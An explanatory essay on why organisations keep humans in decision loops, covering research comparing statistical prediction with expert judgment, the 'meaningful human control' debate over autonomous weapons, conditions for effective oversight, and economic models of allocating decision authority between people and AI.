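# Why organisations keep humans in decision loops, and whether that gives meaningful human control

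## Statistical prediction and human judgment: the background

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or make a decision before it takes effect, usually after seeing the output of a statistical method. Here, "statistical method" means any fixed rule or trained model that turns data into a prediction or recommendation, from a formula short enough to work out on paper to a large AI system. Organisations keep humans in the loop for loans, parole, medical diagnosis, hiring and stock orders, often where the statistical method alone predicts better than the person does.

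Suppose a food manufacturer's forecasting software predicts that shops will order 1,000 cases of a soup next month. A planner thinks this is too low and changes it to 1,200, and the factory makes 1,200. The planner's change is an override, a decision to change or reject the machine's output. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, reports that most companies work roughly like this, starting from a statistical forecast and then often adjusting it. Some overrides improve the forecast and others make it worse. But for almost a century, researchers have found that statistical methods do at least as well as experts, and often better, across many kinds of prediction. This raises the question of why companies still pay people to adjust the software's forecasts.

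### Formulas against experts

The comparisons began in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as his age, offence and earlier record, experts considered favourable. Prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts gave their own opinions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, judge that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists were also undecided about a sizable fraction of the men, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

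Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 studies of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" Meehl meant that an expert combines the facts informally, in the head; in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines them. The rule did as well as the experts or better in every study. (Meehl had scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction to its statistics made it a draw.)

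In several of these studies the experts had more information than the formula did. Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude test score and high school grades. The counsellors had both of those, plus other test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the equation did, and men's less well. Wittman's 1941 study tested a scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 ratings, many of them the sort of loose impression that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work. It was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff were right for 52% and 49%. The staff probably had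 an unfair advantage, because they also judged the outcomes at a staff meeting.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later reviewed a much larger set of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Across 617 separate comparisons, they found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average than experts. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a clear win only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that test, mechanical methods won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. Under other ways of analysing the data, the share of clear wins for mechanical methods falls from 47% to as little as 33%.

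In about half of the studies, the experts and the computer were about equally accurate, so the claim that "the computer is usually closer" needs qualifying. The experts had extra information in most of the studies but did clearly better in only eight. Those eight had nothing obvious in common, and experience and training made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl looked for a field or profession in which experts did better and could not find one.

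### Why crude formulas do well

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula can beat an expert without carefully fitted weights. Dawes compared ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one (this figure covers only 23 of the 111 students). A formula with fitted weights for test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on fresh data. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights gave 0.48. In all five data sets that Dawes presents, equal weights beat the average judge, and random weights with only their direction fixed in advance matched or beat the average judge.

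This is because the exact weights matter little as long as each factor counts in the right direction. If X and Y are unrelated factors measured on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. A formula also applies the same weights to every case, which people don't do. *Building a More Intelligent Enterprise*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which nine radiologists judged 96 suspected stomach ulcers twice, a week apart, and changed their assessment in 23% of cases.

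Experts still have a role in statistical prediction. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

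There is also a mathematical reason for the formula's success, which Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out. Put everyone with the same recorded data into one group, and let q be the share of that group for whom the event happens. Someone predicts the event with probability p for each member, and a judge scores the predictions by their squared error. The average error in the group is then

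q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody working from those data can eliminate the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero only when the prediction p equals the group's own rate q, so q is the best prediction and any other is less accurate. We can estimate q from past cases as long as the future resembles the past. An expert with the same data can match, but not beat, a method that uses the correct rate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure, here average accuracy, already determines which method is best.

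The argument is good, but it does not explain the whole record. It shows that the best possible rule cannot do worse than a person who has the same information, but not that a rough sum with equal weights would beat a professional, or that Sarbin's counsellors would gain nothing from an interview. Those are empirical findings about people and could have been different.

The algebra does show that an expert could do better by using facts outside the recorded data. Meehl's example, which Recht retells, is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table that Friday. Meehl accepted this, but still wanted someone to check how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and to ignore them if the table does better.

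### What the comparisons leave out

Meehl limited his comparison of clinical and statistical prediction to questions with a short list of possible answers and to data that a rule could process. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, as Recht points out, and did not want to do away with clinicians.

People also have to decide what a formula should aim for. Dawes describes how Denver's police, civil liberties groups and city officials argued in 1974 over a new type of bullet, each side defending or attacking particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do. Their main aims were to stop an attacker, limit the severity of injuries and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts scored the bullets on each aim. Adding the scores with equal weights identified one bullet, which the city council accepted. The arithmetic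 was simple, but it could not begin until people had settled the aims. The problem is harder in graduate admissions because a university may care most about a student's whole career, which nobody can measure in time to fit a formula.

Rare events are difficult for a different reason, the shortage of past cases. Dawes says that fitted weights become reliable only with roughly 15 or 20 past cases for each factor, and a company may have experienced only one port closure, or none. Recht notes that statistical rules also lose accuracy as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores go out of date within years but stay in use for decades. MIT Sloan Management Review observes that people can be good at noticing when a model is out of date. However, neither people nor models can do much better than guess when conditions break completely with the past.

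These studies rank two ways of making a prediction. Their largest gap, for judging a human in the loop, is that they were not designed to test what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and can then change it, which is the planner's job.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

Older formulas needed data on similar past cases, but current AI systems can search the news and estimate the probability of a one-off event, such as a company filing for a stock market listing by a given date. The MIT Sloan Management Review article, written before these systems existed, predicted that computers would do better on familiar tasks with plenty of data and that people would do better on unique ones.

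Human forecasters have nearly lost their advantage over AI, at least in forecasting tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03 points. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems individually. The choice of systems also matters, since a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

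A second forecasting contest gave a similar result. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post from the Forecasting Research Institute, finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The evidence on the human side is weaker, because the institute last collected human predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

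Both contests use questions for which an AI system can look up most of the relevant information. A buyer's remark to the soup company's sales team is not online, so equal performance by AI systems and people on public questions does not show which of them should make the final decision about the soup.

### In, on and over the loop

People kept in a decision process can have quite different jobs. A planner in the loop approves each forecast before the factory acts on it. A planner on the loop lets the software place orders by itself, monitors them and steps in when something looks wrong. A planner over the loop sets the goals, such as how often shops may run out of soup, decides which products the software handles, and reviews the results every few months.

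People use these labels loosely, and real arrangements mix them. In the 1970s, Dawes knew of four American universities that ranked applicants by formula. All four used the formula only to screen out weaker candidates and left the final choice to human judgment.

### Four reasons for keeping a person

Organisations and researchers give four main reasons for the planner's job.

The most familiar case is unmodelled information. The planner may have relevant facts that the software lacks, such as news of a rival's delivery problems. Economists call this private information. *Human judgment* notes that some of it, like a salesperson's sense of a customer's mood, is hard to put into any model.

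People who feel ownership of a decision may work harder to carry it out. A sales team, for example, may push harder to sell 1,200 cases if it helped arrive at that figure than if a program produced it.

Forecasting is political because forecasts affect budgets, bonuses and factory time, so departments have an interest in being able to change them. For example, salespeople whose targets are based on the forecast may push for a lower one, while planners whose bosses insist on a financial target may keep the forecast too high.

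Customers, courts and regulators demand accountability, meaning that someone can explain a decision and answer for it. A signature identifies a person, but that person may not have meaningful human control, which is the ability to understand, judge and change the outcome.

One override can serve several of these purposes at once, and the reason a planner types into the comment box may not be their actual reason for the override.

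A person kept in a decision loop can trust the machine too little or too much. Algorithm aversion, the first of these errors, is the tendency to reject a machine's output even though it is more accurate than one's own judgment. People tend to forgive a human expert's mistakes but quickly lose trust in an algorithm that makes similar ones. Dawes came across a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that had stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who did better.

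Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is hard to detect from approval rates alone. A planner who approves 99 forecasts out of 100 may have stopped reading them, or may have read every one and rightly found little to change.

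## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument about weapons. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note about unmanned aircraft that search an area and report possible targets to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on their own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. In March 2013 a defence minister nevertheless promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

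The next month the British campaign group Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), replied that the promise meant little without a definition, because someone always sets a few parameters of a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over each attack, with at least three elements. The operator must have information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later said that it is not enough for a person to press a button in response to a computer prompt.

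Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has led the talks since 2017, as Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" became vaguer as it spread. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that people began to leave out "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether a person had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The experts have also used a related term, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed.

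At the 2024 talks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy warned that states might resort to "nominal human control" unless they specified what control required (GCSP, 2024). Nominal control means that a person formally decides but has little effect on the outcome. The centre also raised automation bias, which can produce nominal control even where nobody intends it.

The talks have not yet produced a treaty. In September 2026 the experts finished three years of work with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls significantly watered down. On 21 November the convention's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them, but the convention decides by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls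 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The states gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term has moved into many other fields. Article 36's three elements suit missile strikes better than mortgage decisions, so civilian uses needed a more general account.

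### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their account of such control on a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, the process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons and be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia who knows he should help someone in the street but cannot make himself go outside fails the first condition, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply similar conditions to it.

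The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Good results so far don't prove that a system meets this condition. Researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and it classified new pictures correctly. But it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

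Suppose a bank refuses a baker a £20,000 loan. The bank's reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant probably can't repay it. Its model gave the baker a low score because her shop took no money for four months last year, when she closed to replace the ovens. Business has since recovered. The bank should refuse her if her shop is failing and lend if it is healthy, but the model uses only monthly takings and cannot distinguish a refit from a failure. The bank would refuse her in both cases, so its decision does not track its own reason for refusing loans.

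The tracking condition applies to the whole process, including the people in it. If a loan officer phones the baker, hears about the ovens and approves the loan, the process meets the condition again without any change to the model.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. At the baker's bank, the model's developer knows that it cannot recognise a refit, but thinks refusals are the branch's responsibility. The officer who signs the letter expects the baker to blame him, but believes that the score already allows for temporary closures. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders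 who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The bank could fix the problem by teaching the officer that the score doesn't allow for closures, or by making refusals the responsibility of a head of credit who understands the model.

Either condition can hold without the other. If the bank bought a better model that recognised refits, and everyone who understood the model then left, the bank's decisions would track the right reasons but nobody could answer for them.

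Neither condition guarantees a good decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty. Whether a decision meets the tracking condition also depends on which reasons count as relevant, so people who disagree about whether a bank should care why a shop closed will disagree about whether its refusals meet the condition.

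### What the person overseeing a system needs

The bank could satisfy tracking and tracing without anyone opening the baker's file. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) look instead at the person whose job is to oversee a system. They assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

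Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory worker whose stop button is broken lacks it, however alert and well informed she is. A loan officer also lacks it if ticking a box marked "disagree" doesn't stop the refusal from going out. Sterz and colleagues call options like these "pseudo-options".

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. An officer may have full power to reverse the baker's refusal, be thinking clearly and want to get it right, but if the screen shows only a score, he has no way of knowing that this refusal should be reversed.

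Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who lacks it while overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The overseer soon lacks knowledge too, because they miss things when they aren't paying attention. Only self-control fails when an operator sees the danger, has a working stop button and wants to press it, but freezes.

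Fitting intentions are those the role calls for. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires and still deliberately override high rankings for people of colour. Conflicting duties are a more ordinary problem. A hiring manager may have to guard against unfairness but also invite only the candidates who look strongest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops about the design of oversight jobs, suggests that more satisfying work could improve people's intentions, although it would not stop someone who meant harm.

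Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, which gives them a short formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The racist overseer is therefore fully responsible but still ineffective. The officer with the useless tick box is not responsible for the refusal, even though his name is on the letter. If the bank blames him, he becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system they barely controlled.

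Some evidence suggests that people see their own position similarly. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, but the experiment did not test whether meeting the four conditions prevents crashes. Sterz and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given job.

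The conditions can also conflict. People who have to justify their decisions may check more carefully. But if an officer has to file a report only when he overrides the machine, he may let a refusal stand because he isn't sure he can explain his doubts.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Reducing risk is only one reason for having a person in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers who require a human rarely say what the human is for, so no one can judge whether the requirement has worked. They describe nine possible roles for the human. The examples from the baker's bank are hypothetical.

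| Role | What the person is there to do | At the baker's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Notices that the shop closed for a refit |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halts refusals when the model receives faulty data |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Explains the refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected with respect | Meets the baker and listens to her |
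| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Signs the letter and answers for it |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has acted, or represent human values | Appears in the bank's policy as "human review" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds each refusal for a day |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | Keeps a post at the branch |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Helps the baker enter her accounts |

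One person often has several of these roles, and can do well in one while contributing nothing in another. An officer who cannot change a score may still explain it clearly and treat the baker with respect. A back-office checker may do a good job of correcting hundreds of files but never give an applicant a hearing.

In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain distrusted a new navigation system and had put it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed some safeguards. Control of the steering then moved between stations, and the on-screen notice was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The crew were there to keep the ship safe if the technology failed, but the system's design left them unable to do so. The captain could still fill the accountability role. The Navy found him at fault and charged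 him with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

A person can also do a single job only partly. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, at first without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. Even if they do, they still approved many false accusations.

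Several of the nine roles require no control. A bank can truthfully advertise a "human in the loop" when that person is there only to preserve a job or satisfy a written policy. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this use of the phrase to greenwashing. They advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it.

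Crootof and colleagues wrote their list with regulators in mind and do not claim it is complete. It does not include ownership and internal politics, two reasons for keeping a person in the loop that do not depend on making decisions more accurate.

### Control through design and institutions

The main objection to looking for human control in individual decisions is that control belongs with designers and institutions. In lending, whoever chooses the model's data, sets the cut-off score and decides when to withdraw the model affects every applicant, while a person who reviews one loan at a time has little influence over lending as a whole.

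In the debate over autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that nobody needs to take part in the attack itself if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures, because they will then use a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Ships already carry anti-missile systems that fire automatically, and people defend these as lawful on similar grounds, since the operator understands the sensors and limits where and for how long the systems run. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close to the event in time or space. Giving driverless cars their own lanes, for example, can keep them under control even if they cannot deal safely with cyclists.

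The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also supports the objection. The operators had the power to act, but the plant's design deprived them of the information they needed. Their instruments indicated that an open valve was closed, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. Without that information, they took actions that uncovered the core, which makes the partial meltdown look like human error. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine, instead of carelessly adding a person to it.

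Defenders of control over single decisions reply that designers can provide only for what they foresee. The people who built the bank's model, for example, did not think about ovens. The philosopher Peter Asaro, among others, insists that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The campaign group Article 36 argues that someone has to make a moral judgment about each attack, because the laws of war forbid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no formula determines what is excessive.

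Even when control moves to a higher level, the person there must be capable of exercising it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue against Roorda. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the civilians nearby, whether the staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with it. A commander can follow the official procedure without understanding these things.

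The objection is right about errors that repeat. If the model misreads every temporary closure, better data will help far more applicants than a tired officer reading files. But the bank still needs someone who can reopen the baker's case, because some circumstances will always be missing from the data. How much control each decision needs also depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. A food company can correct a bad soup order next month, so a planner over the loop, who sets the goals and reviews the results, may be enough. Nobody can reverse an attack, and finding a pattern of errors afterwards does not help the people already killed.

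### A five-point checklist

Crootof and colleagues name four things a person needs to make the final decision: power, information, judgment and time. Sterz and colleagues add intentions. Together these give five practical questions, which apply to a head of credit as much as to a loan officer. They are not legal tests, and a person who passes all five may still approve everything, perhaps because the machine is usually right. But someone who clearly fails even one probably has only nominal control.

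- Information: can the person see the facts behind the output, and find out relevant facts that the model lacks?
- Competence: do they know the subject and the machine well enough to recognise a wrong output?
- Time: do they have long enough for each case, and are they alert enough to use it?
- Authority: can they change the outcome in practice? Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.
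- Incentive: are they better off, in pay, workload or reputation, if they correct the machine when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right?

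## Economic models of who should decide

A manager may have the right to reject every recommendation she receives and still control very few of the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, showed that this can happen even if she is sensible and works as hard as the job is worth. They wrote about bosses and employees, but their argument also applies to a manager who approves a model's proposals. Later economists have adapted it to ask when a firm should leave a decision with a person.

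### Why real authority goes to whoever has the information

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and an employee (economists call them the principal and the agent) must choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look identical at first, and some are so bad that neither person would choose one at random. The boss's favourite would earn her B. The employee's favourite is worth b to him, perhaps because it is less work or helps his career. It earns the boss αB on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well his preferences serve her.

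Both then investigate. The boss finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the employee with probability e. A higher probability takes more effort. The boss keeps formal authority, so she can reject anything he suggests. What happens next depends on who knows what:

- If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite and earns B.
- If only the employee knows, he recommends his favourite. She can say no, but then she earns nothing, and picking a different project herself would risk disaster. She approves, and earns αB on average.
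- If neither knows, they do nothing.

Before the cost of her effort, the boss can therefore expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The employee has real authority whenever he has relevant information that his manager lacks. She keeps all her rights, but approving his proposal is the best she can do with the information she has.

The boss gains less from investigating further when the employee's recommendations are better. Becoming fully informed is worth (1 − αe)B to her. Suppose the best choice is worth £1,000 and the employee always has a recommendation. If his recommendations earn 80% of that on average, full information is worth £200 to her. If they earn 98%, it is worth £20, which may not cover her time. Aghion and Tirole show that she also checks less when she supervises more people or when the decision is urgent. If she trusts the employee enough, she approves his recommendations without checking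 them.

Checking also gives employees less reason to investigate, because a well-informed boss will often overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its bosses have rather too many people to supervise, because an overloaded boss cannot interfere much. Giving employees formal authority increases their incentive to investigate further, because then nobody can overrule them.

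### A manager who signs what a model proposes

The soup company's forecasting software can take the employee's place in this model, with a manager who must approve its orders. The software's target may differ from the company's, even though it has no career to advance. If it minimises the average forecasting error, it treats 100 cases too many and 100 too few as equally bad, even if empty shelves cost the company far more than leftover soup. The more this mismatch matters, the lower α is.

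The rest of the argument also applies to software. It always produces a recommendation, and the manager seldom has information that it lacks. Replacing its figure with a guess would usually do harm, so she signs off on it. Real authority has passed to the software, or more exactly to the people who chose its data and its target. But software doesn't work harder when the manager leaves it alone, so the company gains nothing by overloading her.

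Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often bosses overrule their subordinates, corrected for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. The count can also mislead because it depends on both how much bosses check and how often the proposals are wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben each sign 1,000 orders proposed by software and override 18. Ann properly checks 90% of hers, and her software is wrong 2% of the time, so she corrects 18 of 20 errors. Ben properly checks 10% of his, and his software is wrong 18% of the time, so he corrects 18 of 180. Their override rates are the same, but Ann misses two errors and Ben misses 162.

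When a company uses a commercial language model, the vendor also influences its decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes three levels of control: the vendor trains the model, the company writes its instructions and designs the workflow, and the manager asks questions and judges the answers. Neither the company nor the manager can undo the vendor's training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. A manager who considers only the options the model offers may therefore be choosing from a range that the vendor has already narrowed.

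Some workers lack even the formal right to decide. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which looks at workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management, found that in finance the system made the important decision and staff had to explain it to customers.

Formal authority is still useful to a manager who knows little. In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss approves a project only after the employee gives her evidence that it would not lose money. The soup manager could refuse to sign until the developers show her how the software handles a product that a shop has just put on promotion. This works only if she can verify the evidence and her refusal stops the order.

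### Leaving the decision with a person to keep them looking

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, kept the same projects but gave the boss an AI that investigates for her. The AI finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, at no extra cost, and recommends the firm's favourite. The employee still has to work to find out, and still prefers his own favourite. The firm decides beforehand whose choice prevails if both have found out. If only one has, the firm follows that recommendation. The firm can expect:

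- if the employee has the final word, eαB + (1 − e)EB
- if the AI has the final word, EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the employee's effort e is the same either way, the firm does at least as well when the AI makes the final decision. When the employee decides, the firm loses eE(1 − α)B, because he picks the option he prefers when he and the AI have both found the answer. The only reason to leave the decision with him is therefore that he may work harder.

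The human has more reason to make an effort if he has the final word. The firm's favourite project is worth βb to him, where β is at most 1. Extra effort brings him (1 − Eβ)b per unit if he has the final word, but only (1 − E)b if the AI has it, because his findings then have no effect whenever the AI has an answer. Athey and colleagues call this effort "learning", by which they mean finding out about the case in hand, for example by phoning a shop, rather than becoming more skilled.

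The table applies their formulas to an illustrative case with B = 100, b = 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and an effort cost of e²/2.

| AI's reliability (E) | Effort if the employee decides | Firm's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 80.0 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 72.5 | 0.50 | 70.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 76.5 | 0.30 | 77.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 84.5 | 0.10 | 90.8 |

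If the AI's reliability is 0.5, the firm should leave the decision with the employee, even though the AI's recommendations serve the firm better than the employee's do. At 0.7, the AI should decide. But in both cases the firm earns less than the 80 it would get with no AI, because the employee puts in less effort and the AI doesn't fully make up for it. With these numbers, an AI is not worth having until its reliability reaches 0.75. This is why a firm might deliberately invest less in a reliable AI than it could.

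The result depends heavily on the employee. The example makes the optimistic assumption that he always finds the answer when he works alone. If he cares half as much about the outcome (b = 0.5), the firm earns 40 without an AI and about 61 with an AI of reliability 0.5. Holding back a better AI makes sense only where people do good work unaided and put in much less effort when they have an AI to help.

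Athey and colleagues also describe a stranger option, "antagonistic AI". The firm biases the AI towards projects that the employee particularly dislikes, and he works harder so that the firm won't need the AI's recommendation. The firm loses whenever it follows a biased recommendation, so the approach benefits the firm only if the bias hurts the employee much more than the firm. Once the AI is nearly perfect, the firm needs none of these devices and should give the AI the decision and keep improving it.

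Their model covers a single decision, but over several years people may also lose their skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to stay as good as they are:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is how often the AI fails, φ is how fast people gain skill from its failures, and γ is how fast they lose skill when they rely on it. If φ is ten times γ, people must do half the work themselves when the AI fails in 10% of cases, and 91% when it fails in 1%. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine cases in ten. The formula assumes that people gain no skill from checking a correct output. If they do gain some, the share is lower.

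### Do people work less when the AI is better?

The best-known test of the effort argument is the experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a skills survey had already measured. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right in 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of cases, and they knew how accurate it was.

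The recruiters did put in less effort when the AI was better. Those with the 85% AI spent about 19 seconds on each application and followed its advice 74% of the time, compared with about 30 seconds and 53% for those with the 75% AI. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The group with the worse AI did better on a score that also took confidence into account (p of about 0.05). When answers were scored only as right or wrong, the two groups were almost level, at about 75.4% and 74.4%, and recruiters without any AI managed 72.3%.

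Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85%-accurate AI would have outperformed the recruiters who used it by about ten percentage points on its own. On this task, the firm should have removed the recruiters instead of looking for an AI that kept them attentive. Collins adds that the instructions described the better AI in more favourable terms as well as giving a higher accuracy figure, so the wording may have caused some of the difference. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate.

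*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) poses a larger problem for the idea of holding AI back. In its experiment, people online judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability and sometimes without. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the drop was too small to justify telling them less. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases made almost no difference.

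Their experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The participants were lay people checking public facts, and few of them could have known anything relevant that the AI did not. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who may know things the AI doesn't, such as a planner who has just spoken to a customer.

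### When an override pays

Effort matters because it may help a person find a fact that the model lacks. Whether the person then improves on the model depends on how often their overrides are right and on what is at stake.

Suppose a right override gains the firm g compared with leaving the machine's output alone, and a wrong one loses l. If a share p of overrides are right, the average override brings in

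pg − (1 − p)l

This is positive only if p is greater than l/(g + l). When gains and losses are equal, more than half of the overrides must be right. When a right override gains twice as much as a wrong one loses, more than a third must be right.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a model gets 950 right and 50 wrong because those 50 depend on information it doesn't have. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors, and each correction gains the firm 10. She also wrongly overrides the model in 76 cases, and each of these loses 5. The firm gains 300 and loses 380, so it is 80 worse off than if it had followed the model every time. Only 28% of her overrides were right, and the firm would have gained from them only if more than 33% had been.

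If she catches the same 30 errors but wrongly overrides only 28 cases, the firm gains 300, loses 140 and ends up 160 ahead. Her knowledge is the same in both versions, but here she acts less often when she has nothing to add. The sum leaves out the 20 errors she missed, because the firm would have suffered them without her too.

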